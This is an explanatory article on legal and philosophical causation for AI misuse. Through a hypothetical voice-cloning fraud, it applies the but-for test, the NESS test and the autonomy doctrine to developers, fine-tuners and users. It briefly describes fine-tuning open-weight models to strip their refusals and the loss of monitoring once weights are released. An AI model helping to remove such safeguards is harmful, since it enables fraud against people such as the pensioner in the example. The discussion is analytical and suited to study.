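# Causal responsibility for AI misuse among developers, fine-tuners and users

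## Who is in the chain, and what it means to cause a harm

Causal responsibility for AI misuse is a problem in law and moral philosophy. It concerns which of the people who made it possible for someone to do harm with an AI system count as having caused that harm, and which of them should answer for it. Misuse here means use by someone who intends a wrong or knowingly risks one. A company trained the model that person used, somebody else may have altered it, and another company may have offered it to the public. The same dispute arises whenever one person supplies the means and another does the wrong, so most of the ideas come from older arguments about gun sellers, employers and careless custodians.

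The AI system itself is not a candidate for blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, exclude it because no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, and because it cannot choose to act differently. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, prefers to describe harm as mediated by AI rather than caused by it. On that account, the hard part for tort law (the law of civil wrongs, under which victims sue for compensation) is that so many people are involved in the causal links between human conduct and the harm.

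### A case of voice fraud

In a hypothetical case, a lab trains a model that can reproduce a voice from a recording, and trains it to refuse requests to impersonate other people. The lab releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, so that anyone can download and run it. A hobbyist downloads the weights, trains the model a little further until it no longer refuses impersonation, and publishes the altered version. A user who has never dealt with the lab or the hobbyist downloads that version, uses it to imitate a pensioner's grandson on the telephone, and defrauds the pensioner of £10,000.

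The hobbyist is a realistic figure. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a government-backed review of the evidence, cites analyses that found numerous open models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes verifiable cases of concrete harm from a modified model as "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is so hard to prove that the modification made the difference.

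### The four roles

The *developer* trains and releases the original model. A *fine-tuner* trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, which changes its behaviour. A *deployer* offers a model to others inside a product or service. The *user* gives the system the instructions that lead to the harm. In the example, the lab is the developer, the hobbyist is the fine-tuner and the fraudster is the user. Nobody is a deployer, because the fraudster runs the model on his own computer. If the hobbyist had put the altered model on a website where visitors could type in a script, he would have been both fine-tuner and deployer.

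A company can also fill more than one role. Williams and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which develops the GPT models and runs a store for applications built on them. Their map of the chain has more than four roles, including suppliers of data and computing power at one end and, further along, the hubs from which people download models. One hub, Hugging Face, reportedly held over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

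The legal terms for these parties can be misleading. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the European Union's AI Act calls a system's developer its "provider" and the party they call the user its "deployer". The Act's deployer is typically a business, such as a bank that runs somebody else's system. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the main duty concerning misuse that the Act places on deployers of high-risk systems is to take measures to ensure the systems are used according to their instructions. Deployers need not anticipate novel malicious uses.

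The roles also can't always be clearly separated. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that once a second party has fine-tuned a model or built it into something larger, nobody can cleanly determine who is responsible for which behaviour. The voice case is easier than most because the model's refusals disappeared after the hobbyist's work. Even so, the skill at imitation that the fraudster exploited came from the lab.

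The parties differ as much in what they know as in what they control, and none of them controls the whole chain. According to Reed and colleagues, developers are familiar with their models' limitations and known failures, but don't know how people will use the models. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, though they are often smaller firms with less technical ability. Users understand their own purposes best, but may not know about flaws that someone earlier in the chain has found.

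That picture fits firms that use AI in good faith and get a result they did not want, but misuse is different. When a fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the model is working as he wishes, so his ignorance of its flaws hardly matters. The most important fact is his plan, which nobody upstream knows about. The developer may well know that some people will clone voices to steal, but it does not know about this man or this pensioner. Much of the argument over developers is about whether that general knowledge is enough to make them responsible.

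### Hosted models and open weights

A developer's control over a model after release depends on how it was released. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's machines and users send requests over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor usage, limit its rate, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and share the modified model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

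OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. A company that hosts a model can fix it for every user at once, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that legal protections give little practical security once weights are public, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open models despite a licence that prohibited it.

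The contrast is real, but people can overstate it. If the voice model had been hosted, the hobbyist would have had no weights to download, and the lab might have noticed an account cloning strangers' voices. But the lab might also have missed the misuse. Williams and colleagues describe research in which the experimenters covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4, a hosted model, to act on harmful instructions. An open-weight developer also has choices before release. It can restrict access to approved researchers or open access in stages, two of the intermediate options that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes. It can also test its own model for misuse first, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b the way a malicious user would, for biological and chemical tasks and for hacking.

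So the open-weight developer mostly controls one decision, which it makes before it knows who will download the model. A deployer further down the chain can have some control too. If it runs an open model as a service, it can monitor its customers and cut them off, and OpenAI told businesses that they might have to build extra safeguards to match those of its hosted products. In the voice case, no one is in a position to monitor users or cut them off.

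### Cause, blame and liability

The sentence "the lab is responsible for the pensioner's loss" has several meanings, and people confuse them. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four. A party may be a cause of the loss. It may have duties attached to its role, such as testing a model before release. It may be legally liable, meaning it can face a sanction such as an order to pay compensation. Or it may be morally responsible, and so deserve blame. They deliberately set a low standard for the causal sense, which requires only that a party be *a* cause, not the sole or most important one.

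Being a cause of a harm therefore does not entail being liable or blameworthy for it, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), an earlier version of the paper. NHS England had advised people investigating patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" entirely because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues object that investigators who give up causal language will not find out how harms come about. They also warn against inferring that the person who was the nearest human cause should answer for the harm alone, which can make that person a scapegoat. They had in mind operators left in charge of faulty machines. A fraudster held responsible for his own fraud is not a scapegoat, but the claim that he alone is responsible still needs a separate argument.

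Someone can also be liable for a harm without having caused it or being to blame for it. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, gives the standard case of an employer, who is liable for wrongs that employees commit whether or not the employer contributed to them. Someone can also be to blame when no loss occurs. If the pensioner had recognised the trick and hung up, the caller would still have been to blame for attempting a fraud.

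Some rules impose liability without fault. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, for example, makes producers of defective goods liable however careful they were. The Act probably would not apply to the lab, because a purely software system is unlikely to count as "goods". Whittaker reports this in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, having sat in the expert group for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. That statement, published by a team of barristers in July 2026, sets out how existing English law applies to AI. The pensioner would more naturally sue the lab or the hobbyist for negligence, meaning a careless breach of a duty that caused foreseeable harm, and would have to prove causation.

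### Factual cause and proximate cause

Lawyers in the English-speaking world usually divide causation into two steps. The first is to decide whether the defendant's conduct was a *factual cause* of the harm, meaning that it in fact contributed to it. They usually apply the but-for test, asking whether, but for the defendant's action, the victim would "have been harmed as she was" (*Causation in the Law*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the harm would have happened anyway, the defendant is not normally held liable for it.

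All three parties in the voice case pass the simplest test of causation, which is that the harm would not have happened without what they did. The pensioner would have kept the money if the fraudster had not called. The fraudster would have met a refusal without the hobbyist's altered version of the model, and the hobbyist would have had nothing to alter if the lab had not released the original. The pensioner's owning a telephone also passes, which shows how easy the test is to pass.

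The result is less secure than it looks, because it depends on what the lab is said to have done wrong. *Causation in the Law* on Gardner's website notes that an injured road user must often show not only that a negligent motorist caused the injury, but that she caused it *by her negligence*. If the complaint is that the lab released the weights at all, one imagines no release, and no fraud of this kind follows. If the complaint is that the lab's refusals were too weak, one has to imagine a release with stronger refusals and ask whether the hobbyist would have broken those too, and he may well have.

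The lab could also say that the fraudster would have used another model. This is a serious reply when good alternatives exist. When OpenAI tested its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biological tasks, at least one existing open model came close to the same performance on most evaluations without such tuning. If something similar held for voice cloning, the but-for test might clear the lab. But that test would ignore the fact that the fraudster did use the lab's model, which is a known weakness. If two arsonists set separate fires that meet at one house, each can truthfully say that it would have burned anyway. The NESS test is meant to fix this problem by counting an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm.

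In its statement, the Taskforce expects few special difficulties with the but-for test in AI cases. The law firm Freshfields, in its summary *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), adds the caveat that a system may be too opaque for anyone to establish what would have happened otherwise. Whittaker notes that courts may instead ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage.

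The second step is to decide whether the contribution was a *proximate cause* (also called a legal cause), meaning that it was close enough to the harm, or of the right kind, for the contributor to be held responsible. There is no precise test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual formulas, including that the cause must be direct, that the harm must be foreseeable and that it must not come about in a freakish way. It notes that lawyers often treat these as synonyms, although the decided cases show that they are not. Scholars also dispute whether this step is about causation at all or is a policy choice described in causal terms.

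An example from *Causation in the Law* shows that the two steps can have different results. A stabs a man who would have survived in hospital, but a bridge collapses under the ambulance and he drowns. He was in the ambulance because A stabbed him, so A is a factual cause of the drowning. A court would probably still hold that the collapse broke the causal chain. That would end A's responsibility for the death, though the factual link would remain. Lawyers call an event like the collapse a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act), or in America a superseding cause.

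### The question and four answers to it

In the voice case, the hobbyist and then the fraudster acted between the lab's release and the loss. The central question is whether a user's free and deliberate wrong ends the responsibility of a developer, fine-tuner or deployer whose conduct was also a factual cause of the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will plead *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act), and argues that this defence should be limited to cases where the user got past the safeguards by sophisticated means.

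Under the autonomy doctrine, the last person to act freely, deliberately and with knowledge replaces everyone earlier as the one responsible, so the fraudster alone answers for the £10,000. A rival view, based on foresight, also holds earlier parties responsible when the misuse was among the dangers that made their conduct careless. *Operational Agency* (2026) takes a related position, that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause and a negligent developer may still share liability. Supporters of apportionment would divide responsibility among the contributors, which *Acting with AI* (2026) considers harder than establishing a duty of care and impossible to settle by foreseeability alone. A fourth view puts liability on whoever can best prevent the harm. Its rationale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to legal economists, is that liability rules exist to give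 people an incentive to reduce future harm.

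## The NESS test and what it finds when several people contribute

The fraudster's act can end the lab's responsibility only if the lab was a factual cause of the loss. On the simple facts of the voice case, the lab was a factual cause under the but-for test. It may not be one under that test if the loss could have happened another way, as is often true when several models do much the same job.

### Where the but-for test fails

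When two fires meet at a house and each was big enough to burn it down alone, neither caused the destruction under the but-for test, a result almost nobody accepts. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, call this kind of case duplicative causation. In what they call pre-emptive causation, the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives. Neither fire counts as a cause under the but-for test in that case either, although obviously only the first burned the house.

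One popular repair is to describe the harm more finely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, the test is whether the harm would have happened exactly as it did without the defendant's act. Wright and Puppe object that one must already know which fires mattered to choose the details. If the description of the injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury. Adding only the time of the harm does not work either. In a much-discussed example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another, who knows nothing of the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst. The loss of the water killed him, even if he died later than he would have from the poison.

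American courts have often fallen back on asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) approvingly quotes the legal scholar Dan Dobbs, who called this approach "not so much a test as an incantation".

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that an effect rarely, if ever, follows from one condition rather than a set of them. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré applied the idea to law in their 1959 book on causation. They counted a condition as causally relevant if it was needed to complete a set of conditions jointly sufficient for the result.

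The philosopher J. L. Mackie published the best-known version in 1965. He called a cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a short circuit that starts a house fire is insufficient by itself because it also needs something flammable nearby, but it is necessary to that combination, which would not produce a fire without it. The combination is sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, since houses burn down in other ways too. Wright and Puppe point out that Mackie used this formula only to analyse general causal laws. He kept to the but-for test for particular events, so his version does not solve the problem of the two fires.

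The legal scholar Richard Wright took up Hart and Honoré's idea in 1985 and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Ingeborg Puppe had reached much the same test in German in 1980, without knowing Hart and Honoré's work or Mackie's. Under the test, an act was a cause of a harm if and only if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed, were together sufficient for the harm, and would not have been sufficient without the act.

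The NESS test uses a weaker sense of "necessary" than the but-for test. The but-for test requires that the harm would not have happened, in that situation, without the act. The NESS test requires only that one set of conditions sufficient for the harm would no longer be sufficient if the act were removed from it. For the first fire, the set contains that fire, the house, oxygen, dry fuel along the way, and the absence of heavy rain or a fire brigade. Critics say that leaving the second fire out of this set amounts to pretending that it did not exist. Wright and Puppe answer that omitting a condition from a set is not denying it, and that one must still check whether it prevented the listed conditions from causing the harm.

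Another sufficient set contains the second fire but not the first, so both fires are causes. If the house has already burned down when the second fire arrives, the second fire's set is not sufficient, because there is no house left to burn. Only the first fire is then a cause. When there is only one sufficient set, the NESS and but-for tests give the same result.

### The test in a causal model

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) states the test using causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A causal model, M, is a list of variables, with an equation for each variable whose value the model explains. The context, u, sets the values the model takes as given. In the voice case, each variable is 1 if the event it represents happened and 0 if it did not. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

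Let C = c be the possible cause (the variable C having the value c), E = e the effect, and W = w any group of other variables with their values. A group of values is *sufficient* for E = e if the equation for E yields e whenever those values hold, whatever values the remaining variables take. Then C = c *directly NESS-causes* E = e if some W = w meets three conditions:

- (M, u) ⊨ C = c ∧ W = w. The sign ⊨ means that what follows it is true in that model and context, so C = c and W = w both actually happened.
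- {C = c, W = w} is sufficient for E = e.
- W = w without C = c is not sufficient for E = e.

Beckers calls W = w the witness. Since causes often work through intermediate steps, C = c *NESS-causes* E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from C = c to E = e.

For the voice case, let L stand for the lab's release of the weights, H for the hobbyist's decision to train away the refusals and publish the result, and F for the fraudster's decision to rob the pensioner. B stands for the pensioner's believing the caller and having the money. These four come from the context, and all of them equal 1. Three equations give the rest:

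- A = L ∧ H (the altered model is available)
- T = A ∧ F (the fraudster telephones in the grandson's voice)
- E = T ∧ B (the pensioner loses £10,000)

In ordinary terms the sufficient set is the release, the hobbyist's work, the fraudster's decision and the pensioner's belief, against a background of working telephones and banks. Take out any one of the four and the rest do not produce the loss. Beckers's definition reaches the lab in three steps:

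1. L = 1 and H = 1 are sufficient for A = 1, and H = 1 alone is not. So the release directly NESS-causes the availability of the altered model, with the hobbyist's decision as witness.
2. A = 1 and F = 1 are sufficient for T = 1, and F = 1 alone is not. So the altered model's availability directly NESS-causes the call.
3. T = 1 and B = 1 are sufficient for E = 1, and B = 1 alone is not. So the call directly NESS-causes the loss.

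The chain is complete, so the release is a NESS cause of the loss. Swapping L and H in the first step gives the same result for the hobbyist. The fraudster's decision joins the chain at the second step.

This causal model has no equation for F, so it does not imply that the lab made the fraudster do anything. He decides freely, but the lab is still a cause because he needed a tool to carry out his decision. The tool may also have tempted him. Wright and Puppe describe that influence differently. Wright thinks human decisions obey causal laws, while Puppe holds that causing someone's decision means giving them reasons they accept. Both agree that if the fraudster noticed how easy the tool made the fraud and counted that in favour of his plan, the tool's availability contributed to his decision.

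### "Someone else would have supplied it"

Now suppose that an equally good rival model was available. The fraudster never used it, but he would have if the hobbyist's model had not existed. Let R = 1 mean that the rival was available, and let Q stand for a call made with it. He makes that call only if he has not made the first one, so Q = R ∧ F ∧ ¬T. The loss becomes E = (T ∨ Q) ∧ B.

Under the but-for test, the lab is not a cause. If L is 0, then A and T are 0 as well, but Q becomes 1 and the pensioner still loses the money. Under the NESS test, the lab is still a cause, because the call that the fraudster actually made, together with the pensioner's belief, is sufficient for the loss, and the causal chain still runs back to the release. The rival's developer is not a cause, because nobody made the call that would have used its model. Beckers gives an example with the same structure, in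 which a trainee assassin shoots his victim while a supervisor stands ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. It is hard to deny that the trainee caused the death.

So the lab cannot deny causation by arguing that somebody else would have supplied a model. But the plain NESS test has an awkward consequence, which Beckers notes in a parallel case of two people throwing rocks at a bottle. If the lab had withheld its model and the fraudster had used the rival's instead, withholding the model would count as a NESS cause of the fraud, because it led to the absence of a call to the lab's model, which led to the call to the rival's.

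That is absurd, and Beckers amends the definition to avoid it. Under the counterfactual NESS (CNESS) definition, C = c must NESS-cause the effect along some path of intermediate variables, and some other value of C must *not* NESS-cause it along that path or any part of it. Releasing the model leads to the loss through A and T. Withholding it would have led to the loss only along the longer path through A, T and Q, so the release is a cause. Withholding the model is not a cause, because releasing it would have led to the same loss through A and T, which form part of that longer path.

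The defence can return at a later stage, as a limit on liability. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, describes a "no-worse-off" limitation, under which a defendant who wrongfully caused a harm is not liable if it would have happened anyway without any wrongful conduct. Courts often leave the defendant to plead and prove this. The limitation looks hard to use in misuse cases, because a fraud committed with the rival model would still have been a fraud. On a literal reading, the lab would have to show that the pensioner would have lost the money without anyone's wrongdoing. Good rival models may matter more to whether it was careless to release the model at all, if it added little to what fraudsters could already do.

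### Several models in one fraud

Suppose instead that the fraudster uses two cloned voices on one call, the grandson's from the lab's model and a police officer's from a rival's, and that either would have convinced the pensioner. As with the two fires, each voice completes a sufficient set that leaves out the other, so both developers are causes, even though each can truthfully say that the pensioner would have paid anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the law universally imposes liability when two culpable people each do something sufficient for the harm, but Wright and Puppe say that a few courts still insist on the but-for test and deny causation in such cases.

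Next, suppose the pensioner was warier and needed two pieces of evidence to be convinced. The fraudster supplied three: the cloned voice, a forged photograph from a second company's model, and a text message written by a third company's chatbot. Any two would have been enough, so no single item was necessary or sufficient, and a test for either property identifies no cause. But the voice and the photograph were sufficient together, and the photograph alone would not have been, so the voice was a necessary part of a sufficient set. The same reasoning applies to the photograph and the message, so all three developers contributed.

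The US Supreme Court considered a case with far more contributors in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). The victim was harmed by knowing that many people possessed images of her abuse as a child. No single possessor's conduct was necessary or sufficient for that harm. The Court described tests other than but-for as "a kind of legal fiction", but still treated each offender's possession as a cause. Wright and Puppe read the decision as an imprecise application of the NESS idea.

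Wright and Puppe disagree about unequal contributions. Suppose a motion needs two votes to pass, and one shareholder casts two votes in favour and another casts one. The first shareholder's votes are enough on their own. Wright still counts the second shareholder as a cause, because he describes the first as having cast "at least one" vote and adds the second's vote to reach the required two. Puppe rejects this redescription, so for her the second shareholder is not a cause.

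The same disagreement would arise if a chatbot improved the wording of a script but the cloned voice would have succeeded anyway. Wright could count the chatbot's help as a cause if the better wording added to the persuasion. He would then expect the law to excuse a trivial contributor on grounds other than causation.

Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects mainly to the widespread use of "substantial factor" in place of the but-for test in cases with several defendants or causes. He thinks the idea of causal sets in the third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes the problem worse. He warns that courts may find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor a sufficient one. Each forgery in the case of the three forgeries fits that description, but this is an objection only if one is willing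 to say that nobody's forgery helped to deceive the pensioner.

Wright and Puppe object to the *Restatement* for a different reason. Its commentary relies on NESS, but its formal rule covers only acts that would each have been a but-for cause if the others had been absent. They say this rule does not distinguish duplicative from pre-emptive causes. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, nevertheless reports that academics generally accept NESS, and that courts increasingly do once they know of it.

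### Monitoring that nobody carried out

An open-weight developer cannot monitor how people use their copies of the model, so this variant assumes that the lab hosts the model itself. The fraudster opens an account and clones the grandson's voice. The lab has no system for detecting accounts that clone strangers' voices, and such a system might have stopped him.

The NESS test treats an omission as a negative condition. Mill had already observed that a set of sufficient conditions almost always includes the absence of things that would have prevented the result. If D stands for the lab detecting the fraudster in time and closing his account, the call now depends on T = F ∧ ¬D, and D is 0 because the lab did not do this. If an effective detection system would have caught him, its absence is a necessary element of the sufficient set, and the omission is a cause.

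The NESS test has no advantage over the but-for test when a missing safeguard only might have prevented the harm, because both tests require someone to decide whether the safeguard would have worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a sailor who drowned when there was no life preserver on board. Nobody could establish whether a crewmate would have thrown one in time and near enough.

Suppose the best detection systems catch 60 per cent of such accounts. Some courts and many academics would treat any probability above one half as proof. Wright and Puppe say a general rate is not enough, and the court must believe that the system would have worked in this case. Logs showing that the account had cloned thirty voices in a week, a pattern ordinary systems flag, would be much better evidence than the 60 per cent rate.

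Cases with two missing safeguards are harder still. Suppose the lab was supposed to send alerts to a separate company that offered its model to the public, and this deployer was supposed to act on them. The lab sent no alert, and the deployer had nobody to read one. Each can say that doing its own part would not have prevented the harm. On Beckers's formalisation, both omissions are causes because either one was enough to make prevention fail.

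Wright and Puppe would count only the failure that first made prevention impossible, which here is probably the missing alert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts usually hold no one liable in such cases. They also impose no liability for most single omissions, unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim, had undertaken to help or had created the danger. A lab that runs a voice-cloning service might count as having created the danger.

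### Why the release alone is not enough

The release can be a NESS cause of the harm even if the lab's wrongdoing was not. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright argues that the wrongful aspect of the conduct must have contributed to the injury. If a motorist was speeding, for example, her excess speed must have contributed, not merely her driving. Without this requirement, a developer that was careless in some irrelevant way would be responsible for every harm anyone did with its model.

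The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a falling tree that hit a speeding train. The train would not have been under the tree when it fell if it had gone any faster or slower. Its exact speed mattered, but arguably it did not matter that the train was over the limit.

If the complaint against the lab is that nobody should have released such a model openly, the release is itself the wrongful aspect, and the three steps already show that it is a cause. If the complaint is that the refusals were too weak, their weakness is a cause only if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, which depends on what the hobbyist did. Suppose he spent an hour retraining the model, and the same training would have removed even the best refusals a careful lab could have built. The weakness was then not necessary, so the lab's carelessness is not a cause of the fraud, although the release still is.

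Suppose instead that careful refusals would have taken a week to get around, and that the hobbyist was stubborn enough to spend the week. Under the but-for test, the lab is again not a cause, because he would have succeeded eventually. But it is a cause under the NESS test, because he actually succeeded through an hour's work on weak refusals, and an hour would not have been enough had they been careful. The week's work never happened, so it doesn't change this result, just as the fire that arrives too late doesn't. The requirement therefore gives developers less of an excuse than it first appears to.

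The hobbyist can rely on the same requirement. If the fraudster had claimed the recorded voice was his own, and the original model would have accepted that claim, then the hobbyist's removal of the refusals contributed nothing.

Much therefore depends on facts that are hard to establish, and on who must prove them. Usually the victim must. Wright and Puppe cite the legal scholar Sandy Steel for a different rule in Germany, where, once the victim shows that the defendant's conduct as a whole caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the wrongful aspect of that conduct did not. A pensioner who knows nothing about model training would be much better off under the German rule.

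### Objections and replies

The most serious criticism concerns the word "sufficient". Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, discuss Wright's example, in which two collapsed bridges block a river, one farther along than the other, and a ship fails to reach port on time. Wright says that only the first collapse delayed the ship, because the ship never got as far as the second. Fumerton and Kress reply that, given the laws of nature, the second blockage, the ship's position and the lack of another route together imply that the ship will not arrive. If that is all "sufficient" means, the second collapse also passes the NESS test.

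The same reasoning would make the developer of the unused rival model a cause of the fraud, since a determined fraudster with a good substitute available would have succeeded either way. Wright can avoid this by requiring *causal* sufficiency, but Fumerton and Kress say that this defines causation in terms of causation.

Beckers quotes a definition of causal sufficiency from Wright (2011), *The NESS Account of Natural Causation*. A causal law, learned from experience, links a set of conditions to a result and runs only from the conditions to the result. A set is causally sufficient when *every* condition in such a law has been fulfilled. For example, the second bridge can stop a ship only if a ship reaches it, and the rival model can deceive a pensioner only if somebody uses it.

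This gives the right answers but takes causal laws for granted. Beckers accepts that causal models do the same, since their equations already represent causal mechanisms. A philosopher who wants to explain causation in non-causal terms has reason to be dissatisfied. The objection matters less to a court, which already knows that people have to use software before it does anything. The court may not know which model the fraudster used, but a definition of causation can't establish that.

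Fumerton and Kress also doubt that the test can handle chance. They imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom happens to decay. Whoever planted it caused the explosion, yet no earlier set of conditions was sufficient for it. Wright maintains that his account still applies in a world that is only partly random. Puppe would adapt the test to count whatever raised the objective probability of the result, a change Wright rejects. AI models often generate their outputs partly at random, so a request may fail once and succeed the next time. But computers usually produce that randomness by a fixed calculation, so the problem usually does not arise.

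A more practical worry is that the NESS test identifies too many causes. When a railway signalman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, the sufficient set includes the fact that nobody was supervising him. Fumerton and Kress note that Bill Gates was not supervising him either, so Gates's absence also passes the test. In the voice case, the pensioner is a cause because they believed the fake voice, and the grandson is a cause if he posted the video from which the fraudster copied his voice.

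Fumerton and Kress themselves think this is only a minor problem, provided one does not expect a factual test to serve as a moral or legal one. Wright answers that the law examines only *wrongful* conduct. The grandson did nothing wrong by posting a video, so the question of his liability does not arise.

The NESS test does not rank the contributors who pass it. An act either is a NESS condition or is not, so the view that some causes contribute more than others needs a different basis. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who rejects accounts that rest on general causal laws, builds his own around the "substantial factor" formula. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, replies that Moore relies too heavily on his own intuitions.

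The test also does not rank the fraudster's decision above the lab's. His decision, the lab's release and the hobbyist's work all belong to the same set of conditions, and Mill saw no scientific basis for calling one member of a set *the* cause. Hart and Honoré believed that lawyers and ordinary people do have a basis for doing so. Their version of the test was only a first step in their book, which mainly tried to explain why people single out a few causes from the many relevant conditions. Wright kept the test but rejected their account of how people single out causes.

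## The view that the last free wrongdoer alone is responsible

Hart and Honoré's view rests on the kind of choice the fraudster made. He knew what the altered model could do, could have left it alone, and decided to rob a pensioner with it. The lab also acted freely when it released the weights, but the fraudster acted later and intended the pensioner's loss. On this view, anyone tracing responsibility for the loss can stop at his decision and treat the release and the hobbyist's work as part of the situation he exploited.

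### The formula and the principle

In the 1985 second edition of their book, Hart and Honoré wrote that criminal courts normally relieve a first person of responsibility when somebody else then makes a "free, deliberate, and informed" choice to take advantage of what the first person did, provided the two are not working together. They were describing a pattern in the decisions and did not claim that it had no exceptions. The formula excludes partners, so it would not relieve the hobbyist of responsibility if he had altered the model for the fraudster in return for a share of the money.

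Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, stated the idea more strictly in a 1989 article, "Finis for Novus Actus?". He held that only "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter" bears responsibility for the result, along with any accomplices. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (Du Bois-Pedain, 2021) sets out Williams's conditions before criticising them. Under these conditions, a later actor replaces an earlier one if he is old enough to be responsible, is of sound mind and fully knows what he is doing. He must also be free of intimidation or other pressure or stress resulting from the earlier actor's conduct.

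Glanville Williams argued that urging someone to do something and telling them they will benefit can make them much more likely to do it, but does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

According to du Bois-Pedain, Glanville Williams accepted that people can study human behaviour as subject to causal influences, and that judges can consider those influences in sentencing. His doctrine was about who should answer for a result, so it is compatible with the NESS test, under which the lab's release is a factual cause of the fraud. It is also compatible with evidence that cheap voice cloning leads to more fraud, because Williams granted that one person can make another's crime more likely.

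### The heroin case

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, adopted the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. At a hostel in 1996, a resident named Marco Bosque asked Kennedy for something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself, gave the syringe back and soon died.

A jury convicted Kennedy of supplying the drug and of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal twice upheld the manslaughter conviction. The Lords were then asked when it is right to find a supplier guilty of manslaughter if the recipient freely takes the drug and dies of it. They answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never," as the Court of Appeal reported in *R v Keen* (2008).

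Middle Temple's *Respondent's Bundle*, a collection of authorities for a student moot, reprints much of the Lords' reasoning. The Lords assumed that informed adults of sound mind decide for themselves how to act, with exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and those not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. None of these exceptions applied to Bosque, so Kennedy had not caused him to take the heroin. The Lords called the principle "fundamental and not controversial".

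A helper can come very close to the final act without becoming its cause. *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on a New Zealand criminal law blog, notes that the Lords overruled *Rogers*, an earlier decision in which the defendant held a belt around a man's arm while the man injected himself. The Lords accepted that two people might sometimes administer an injection together. In a later case, the defendant, Byram, had found the vein and laid the needle against the skin before the other man pressed the plunger. The Court of Appeal thought a jury could have convicted Byram on that basis, but it quashed his conviction because he had pleaded guilty under the old law.

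In *Kennedy*, the person who made the choice was also the person who died, whereas the pensioner chose nothing. But the Lords stated a wider principle than that people must accept the risks of their own decisions. They quoted Hart and Honoré's sentence about a second person who exploits a situation, and noted that the House had already approved it in *R v Latif* (1996), where a customs officer had carried the smugglers' drugs into the country. *Smith and Hogan's Criminal Law* likewise states that a third party's free, deliberate and informed act relieves the defendant "whether reasonably foreseeable or not". For a lab accused of ignoring obvious misuse, the most valuable part of the doctrine is that it applies even to foreseeable acts.

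The fraudster is also a better example of free choice than Bosque. Du Bois-Pedain finds it strange that the Lords treated a drug addict craving his next fix as a model of free and informed action. The fraudster has no comparable excuse when he downloads software, finds a recording of somebody's grandson and plans a telephone call.

The Lords said that causation depends on the purpose of the rule a court is applying, so the principle does not bind in every area of law. They left standing *Empress Car*, an earlier decision that a company had caused river pollution under a strict-liability statute even though somebody else's ordinary act had let the diesel oil into the river. A legislature could therefore hold developers responsible for some kinds of misuse without contradicting *Kennedy*. The autonomy doctrine is the starting point when no statute has a different purpose.

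### Why stop at the wrongdoer?

The main reason for this view is respect for the later person's choice. Du Bois-Pedain traces the doctrine to a view in the philosophy of action, on which an act that one person controls by his own will cannot also be somebody else's doing. Saying that a lab caused a fraudster's decision treats the decision like water boiling when heated. That is an odd way to describe a competent adult's choice, and the fraudster could use it to shift some of the blame to the lab.

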